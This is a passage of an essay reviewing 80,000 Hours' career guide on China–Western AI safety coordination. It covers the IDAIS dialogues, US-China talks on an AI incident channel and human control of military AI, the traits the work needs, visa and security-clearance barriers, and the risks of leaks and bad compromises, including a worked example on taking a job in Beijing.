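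There is no good evidence that the Shanghai meeting changed a government's policy or a company's practice. Two of the participants, Hinton and Yao, met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and one of the 24 members of the Politburo, just before the conference. A year later Xi mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a public speech, for what contributors to DigiChina believe was the first time. But some Chinese scientists had been raising the subject for years, and another scientist, Zheng Nanning, had briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, before the meeting. Li Qiang said at the conference that humans should always control AI, but his main messages were very similar to those of his speech the year before.

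During the same conference, Concordia AI co-hosted a workshop with Carnegie, Tsinghua and Oxford groups on early warning and coordination in AI crises. Fourteen months later, the US and China agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. The workshop may also have influenced that agreement, but outsiders can't trace this because the participants met under a rule that bars anyone from revealing who said what.

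The series continued in 2026 in London, where participants focused on terrorists, criminals and other non-state groups that might use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). They expected such groups to gain some of the cyberattack abilities that states have within a year. They treated loss of control as one of the broader challenges. The change of emphasis fits what Graylin heard in Shanghai that summer, that China was more likely to cooperate against criminals and terrorists than on AI escaping human control.

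Organising these meetings is also a job, and the most direct form of China–Western coordination. Yet 80,000 Hours lists neither the Safe AI Forum nor Concordia AI as an employer. Leaving out Concordia AI is especially odd because Brian Tse, who runs it, co-wrote the 2018 guide and signed the Shanghai statement.

### What are the two governments discussing?

The official talks now cover some of the same subjects. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed the incident channel to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026 and left chip export controls out of the proposal. China agreed to a channel within a week. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent says he also expects the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

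After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne reports that in the same interview he described a narrower agreement, that no major military operation should start without human involvement. If a general orders an attack and an AI system then picks the targets by itself, the attack satisfies the narrow version but not the broad one.

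The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), reports only that Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate on security risks and keep AI under human control. It does not mention a military agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

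The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. George Chen, a consultant quoted in Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), thinks they may prefer to make progress on farm trade, which is easier than AI. Even so, think tanks have begun to work on the practical side of the AI talks. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covers a discussion Brookings held on this in October.

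### Routes that 80,000 Hours has not investigated

80,000 Hours ends its list with several jobs that it thinks could be valuable but hasn't studied in detail. The first is government work. A person could advise on China and technology policy in the US, the UK or the EU, and Chinese citizens could work on science and technology policy for the Chinese government. The lack of detail on government work is now the biggest gap in the review, because officials will decide what counts as an AI incident and who responds to one. So far they have held talks on AI as part of the trade negotiations, so someone who wants to influence them might do better in a finance or commerce ministry than in a specialist AI institute.

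80,000 Hours also suggests working for international organisations, naming the OECD's AI Policy Observatory and a United Nations panel that finished its work in 2019. A better UN option in 2026 would be its new scientific panel on AI or the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Brookings reports that the Dialogue's first session brought all 193 member states to Geneva that summer.

80,000 Hours also mentions Chinese semiconductor and cloud computing companies, because it thinks expertise in AI hardware could be very useful. But an engineer there would be helping China build the chips that the US is trying to deny it. 80,000 Hours also suggests philanthropy, and notes that Schmidt Futures, founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, has advertised research jobs on technology relations with China. The remaining suggestions are journalism, research on international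 relations, and work at foundations or academic groups that try to improve relations between the great powers in general.

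## Who is suited to this work, and what could go wrong?

80,000 Hours refers readers to its other guides for the general demands of research and policy work. It adds three qualities that matter especially here: language skills and cross-cultural empathy, networking ability, and good judgement.

### The three traits

Strong Mandarin and English improve a person's chances across the field. In jobs in China, people without good Chinese and some familiarity with the culture will struggle to be productive or get promoted. French or German could help with work between China and the EU. Living abroad or working in a very culturally mixed team is useful practice for any of this work.

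80,000 Hours uses "empathy" to mean "cognitive empathy", or working out what other people believe and why, without necessarily agreeing. An analyst will miss a genuine offer by assuming that Chinese officials only pretend to worry about AI, and will misjudge what China is likely to do by taking every statement at face value. Colleagues hostile to the other country make empathy harder, because people pick up attitudes from those around them without noticing. 80,000 Hours advises readers to resist that influence and keep practising empathy.

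Brown (2026), in *The UK is making it impossible to study China honestly*, argues that scholars in Britain must either accept that China is an existential threat or risk attack as "panda huggers". Dunning (2026) has the opposite worry in *The UK's China researchers need more courage*. He accepts that access to China matters, but thinks that understanding the country takes more research of the kind the Communist Party dislikes. He begins with Anne-Marie Brady, a New Zealand expert on the Party. Intruders broke into her office twice and burgled her house, Chinese security agents questioned her friends, and in 2018 a mechanic told her that someone had tampered with her tyres.

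80,000 Hours warns only about absorbing hostility toward China. But a person whose career depends on Chinese visas, invitations and contacts also has a reason to judge China too generously, and that bias is just as hard to notice in oneself.

Networking matters most in policy jobs, where people need contacts to advance and to get things done. It may also have become harder. Swissinfo's *Why Swiss China scholars can't build the China expertise they need* (2026) reports that monitoring and academic peers' reluctance to speak hamper research in China. ChinaFile's *Secure Research on and in China* (2026) reports that scholars, journalists and people from industry met in Berlin in June 2026 to discuss how to work safely.

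80,000 Hours emphasises good judgement above all other traits. People in this field deal with colleagues who have their own agendas, and with employers whose incentives may pull them away from safety. They also have to recognise information hazards, meaning true information that could do damage if it spread. For example, if a researcher finds a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen, they can tell the developer so that the fault gets fixed, but publishing the prompt would let others misuse it. A training method that makes models both safer and more capable is a harder case. Sharing it between the US and China could make both countries' systems safer, but it could also help the country that is behind catch up and so intensify the race.

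80,000 Hours advises people to weigh the benefits and risks of disclosure impartially and to be cautious. This is sensible but hard to follow, since people with poor judgement rarely know they have it. The most practical suggestion is that good judgement often means finding someone else who has it and listening to them.

### Does a person need to be Chinese?

80,000 Hours finds that few jobs outside those needing a security clearance have formal citizenship requirements. But it thinks citizenship matters a lot in practice for work close to the Chinese government, including governance research at Chinese think tanks and universities. Citizenship usually matters little in coordination work, such as cooperation research, translation, or a job at a long-term research group, where a mix of nationalities is often an advantage.

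Technical jobs in China are the category that has changed. 80,000 Hours notes recent efforts to bring more foreigners into Chinese companies and labs, and its main example is the K visa, which China launched on 1 October 2025 for young people in science and technology. Beijing Municipal Government's *China to Launch New Type of Visa for Young Science, Technology Professionals* (2025) promises better terms than the 12 existing visa types on number of entries, validity and length of stay. Takshashila Institution's *The Talent Pill, Red or Blue?* (2025) explains that applicants don't need an employer, so they could enter China before looking for a job.

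In its first months the visa barely functioned. Domino Theory reporters called the consulates in Los Angeles and Tokyo for *China's immigration policy is opening up in theory*, and both advised anyone hoping to reach China soon against applying. Staff at the Shanghai immigration office told a visiting recruiter that they had no detailed instructions. *So… What's Happening With China's K-Visa?* (Wilde, 2025) reports that the visa was still missing from China's official application service in late December. The government may have moved slowly on purpose, because many young Chinese people, already short of jobs, had objected to the visa online. Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group told Domino Theory that the first recipient would probably have a connection to China, work in a strategic industry and have done remarkable research in the West.

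China does not appear to have published a count of K visas, and it may have fixed some of these problems during 2026. But other conditions have become tighter. China Briefing's *China Foreigner's Work Permit Salary Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the salary thresholds for ordinary work permits are rising. Since 15 September 2026 China has also examined visa applications and supporting documents more closely, according to Loo (2026), in *China got cool for foreigners. But can they find a job there?*

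Loo found that many more foreigners want to work in China, but that Chinese employers mostly want to hire foreigners for their branches abroad. AI specialists may have better luck than most applicants, but a foreign safety researcher would still be wise to find a lab that will sponsor an ordinary permit, and to treat the K visa as a bonus. The researcher could also consider the branches abroad. 80,000 Hours originally pointed out that people could work at the American offices of Chinese labs without speaking Chinese, and gave Baidu's former Silicon Valley lab as an example, but it dropped the suggestion when it revised the review.

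### How could someone do harm?

One person acting alone can damage the whole field by mistake. If a participant leaks remarks from a private dialogue, for example, the Chinese side could lose permission to attend the next one. The danger grows with the number of people who could make the same mistake. Suppose ten specialists are each deciding whether to leak the same document. A leak would do great harm, but each specialist has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it would help. If they decide separately, the chance that at least one of them leaks it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If they leak it only when at least six of them agree, the chance falls below 0.02%.

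80,000 Hours therefore advises people to build a good network, consult it, and avoid acting alone even when they think it is justified. This is the best of its safeguards, but the calculation assumes that the ten people make their mistakes independently. In a small field where people read the same newsletters and attend the same meetings, they will often make the same mistakes. Asking someone outside the circle, ideally from the other country, is more useful than asking another friend. The rule can also do harm, because a group that waits for agreement will sometimes suppress a warning that the public needed, and 80,000 Hours makes no exception for that case.

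People in this work could help bring about a bad compromise. AI is a dual-use technology, so an agreement that reduces one danger may increase another. For example, American and Chinese experts might agree that AI companies should screen users' requests to catch anyone designing a biological weapon, but the same screening could also be used to identify dissidents. 80,000 Hours asks readers to consider the ratio of benefits to harms, the risk to their own reputation, and the chance that the same or worse would happen without them.

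Those questions are reasonable but offer weak protection, because almost anyone can tell themselves that somebody else would have done the work anyway. It would be safer to set limits before the negotiation starts, when there is no deal to lose. In the screening example, an adviser could refuse to help unless the text specifies which requests companies may search for and who may see the results.

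**Taking the wrong safety job.** Alignment researchers will find it hard to avoid the risk of speeding up a company's products, because a model that follows instructions more reliably is also easier to sell. A safety team can also give a company credibility with regulators and the public, even if managers ignore its advice. 80,000 Hours relies on applicants to check the leadership and the team before they join, and offers to discuss the decision one-on-one.

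There is a good case for taking some of these jobs anyway. The company will probably build its next model with or without the new employee, and one more engineer does little to speed up a large company. Safety staff can test the most capable systems before release, which outsiders often can't do. If a public incident forces managers to take safety seriously, someone inside the company with a plan and the right contacts could achieve more in a month than in the previous three years.

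The argument is strongest for someone who tests for dangerous abilities and can delay a release, and weakest for someone whose work mainly makes the product more pleasant to use. Checking the leadership also protects less than it seems to, because leaders can change their minds. Few Chinese companies may pass that check if most treat safety as a matter of compliance. A new employee could also plan to leave after 18 months if safety work has not changed any product decision.

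### Barriers in the US and the UK

Chinese researchers face growing scrutiny in the US. In July 2026, the US also limited student visas to four years, according to Chen (2026), in *China hints at retaliation after US tightens student and journalist visa rules*. American doctorates often take longer, so the limit affects the people whom 80,000 Hours advises to start with graduate school.

Strong ties to China can also disqualify US citizens from getting a US security clearance, and non-citizens can't get one at all. Helen Toner, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, has suggested that a long stay in China, or close and continuing contact with Chinese nationals, could make a clearance harder to get. 80,000 Hours has also heard that some Western government jobs may exclude people who have only visited China.

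The review's counterexample is Matthew Pottinger, who reported from Beijing for Reuters and *The Wall Street Journal* between 1998 and 2005 and became US deputy national security adviser in 2019. But he worked for Western news organisations and left China 14 years before he took that post. 80,000 Hours expects people who worked for organisations tied to the Chinese government to have more trouble than journalists.

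Working for the employers that 80,000 Hours found on the US Entity List, such as Huawei and the Beijing Academy of AI, carries an additional risk. The Commerce Department had accused the academy of seeking advanced technology for military purposes. A listing alone does not forbid anyone to work for the organisation. However, sharing unpublished technical knowledge can count as an export, so an American employee could break the rules by discussing it with colleagues or bringing it on a laptop.

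The Pentagon has since added two universities whose labs 80,000 Hours recommends, Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong, to a separate list of "problematic" foreign institutions. *China fordert Ende der US-Sanktionen gegen chinesische Forschungseinrichtungen* (任, 2026), published by the Chinese state news site China.org.cn, reports that the list had 130 entries in July 2026, 88 of them in China. A researcher at a Chinese government-linked institute told the site that the universities would find it harder to keep long-term American partners. The Express Tribune also covers China's protest in *China condemns US move to sanction Chinese research institutions* (2026). The Pentagon added the two universities five months after the review was revised, so the review has a warning about the Beijing Academy of AI but none about them.

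Since September 2020, Britain has vetted postgraduate students from China and some other countries who want to study AI or other subjects with military uses. The rules may change again, as the government was preparing a new research security strategy in September 2026. Times Higher Education's *Tighter research security has 'chilling effect' on collaboration* (2026) reported that academics criticised the tighter measures already in place. Applicants should check the current rules before they choose a course.

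### Barriers in China

Chinese citizens can lose career options by studying in the West, because more than six months abroad may disqualify them from some public jobs, such as police posts. 80,000 Hours found no published rule that bars foreigners from jobs handling sensitive government information, but it thinks they are unlikely to get one. If they did, the State Secrets Law would expose them to serious legal risk. The line between ordinary policy work and sensitive information may be unclear, so even in a job that doesn't involve secrets, a foreign researcher would need to be careful about which documents to accept or take home.

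80,000 Hours does not discuss whether China restricts foreign travel by its own AI researchers. This is a serious omission, because a Chinese scientist who can't attend meetings abroad can't do much coordination. Anyone considering a job at a leading Chinese lab should ask about travel restrictions.

On 22 March 2021 China imposed sanctions on ten European individuals and four institutions, including the Berlin think tank MERICS, in response to European sanctions on Chinese officials. The Chinese sanctions barred their targets from travelling to China or doing business with it. China has since relaxed some of them, which the revised text does not mention. It lifted those on members and committees of the European Parliament in April 2025 (European Parliament, *China lifts sanctions against MEPs*). It later dropped those on a Dutch politician who had become trade minister, according to World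 Trade Scanner's *China–Netherlands Trade Reset, Sanctions on Dutch Minister Lifted*.

MERICS did not benefit from the first of these steps. The restrictions on it were still in place in May 2025, according to Table.Media's *Why the EU remains cautious despite partial lifting of Chinese sanctions* (2025). MERICS has kept publishing about China and helped to organise the Berlin workshop on safe research. So a China analyst can still have a career under sanctions, but may lose the contact with China that makes an analyst useful for coordination.

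### Two years in Beijing, or a clearance?

An American machine-learning researcher who speaks good Mandarin might be offered two years of safety research at the Beijing Academy of AI. But she may later want a US government job that requires a security clearance.

| Later job | Probable effect of two years at the academy |
|---|---|
| Safety research with Chinese labs | Opens it, through contacts and a publication record |
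| Coordination work at a nonprofit | Helps |
| Think tank job without a clearance | Probably helps, though some employers may be wary |
| China policy at a Western AI company | Unclear: useful knowledge, but a possible political liability |
| US government job with a clearance | May close it |
| Sensitive projects with US partners | May close them |
| Chinese government work involving secrets | Almost certainly closed to her anyway |

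She can estimate the trade-off with rough numbers. Suppose she has a 40% chance of getting the government job if she stays away from China and a 10% chance if she goes, and she values that job at 10 units and her next-best career at 4. Going to Beijing then reduces her expected value by 0.3 × 6, or 1.8 units. The two years there are worth it only if they bring at least 1.8 units more than two years of safety research elsewhere, including what her contacts and knowledge add to her later work. If she never much wanted the government job, or was unlikely to get it, she loses almost nothing by going.

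The numbers are invented, and she can replace the most important one, the fall from 40% to 10%, only by asking people who know. 80,000 Hours advises speaking to staff at the organisations where a person might later work. Before she accepts, she should find out:

- whether people with similar histories have obtained clearances at the agency she has in mind, and how long they waited
- whether the academy is still on the Entity List, and what an export-control lawyer says she may bring, share or work on
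- who pays for her project, and whether any partner has military links
- whether she may publish her results and leave the country freely
- what records of foreign contacts, payments and travel a clearance investigator would later want to see.

She should also ask whether a less risky option would teach her nearly as much. A university lab that is on neither American list might offer similar research, and a shorter visit would leave her fewer ties to explain. Taking the government job first may not solve the problem, since a former official who knows American secrets would be an awkward recruit for a Chinese lab.
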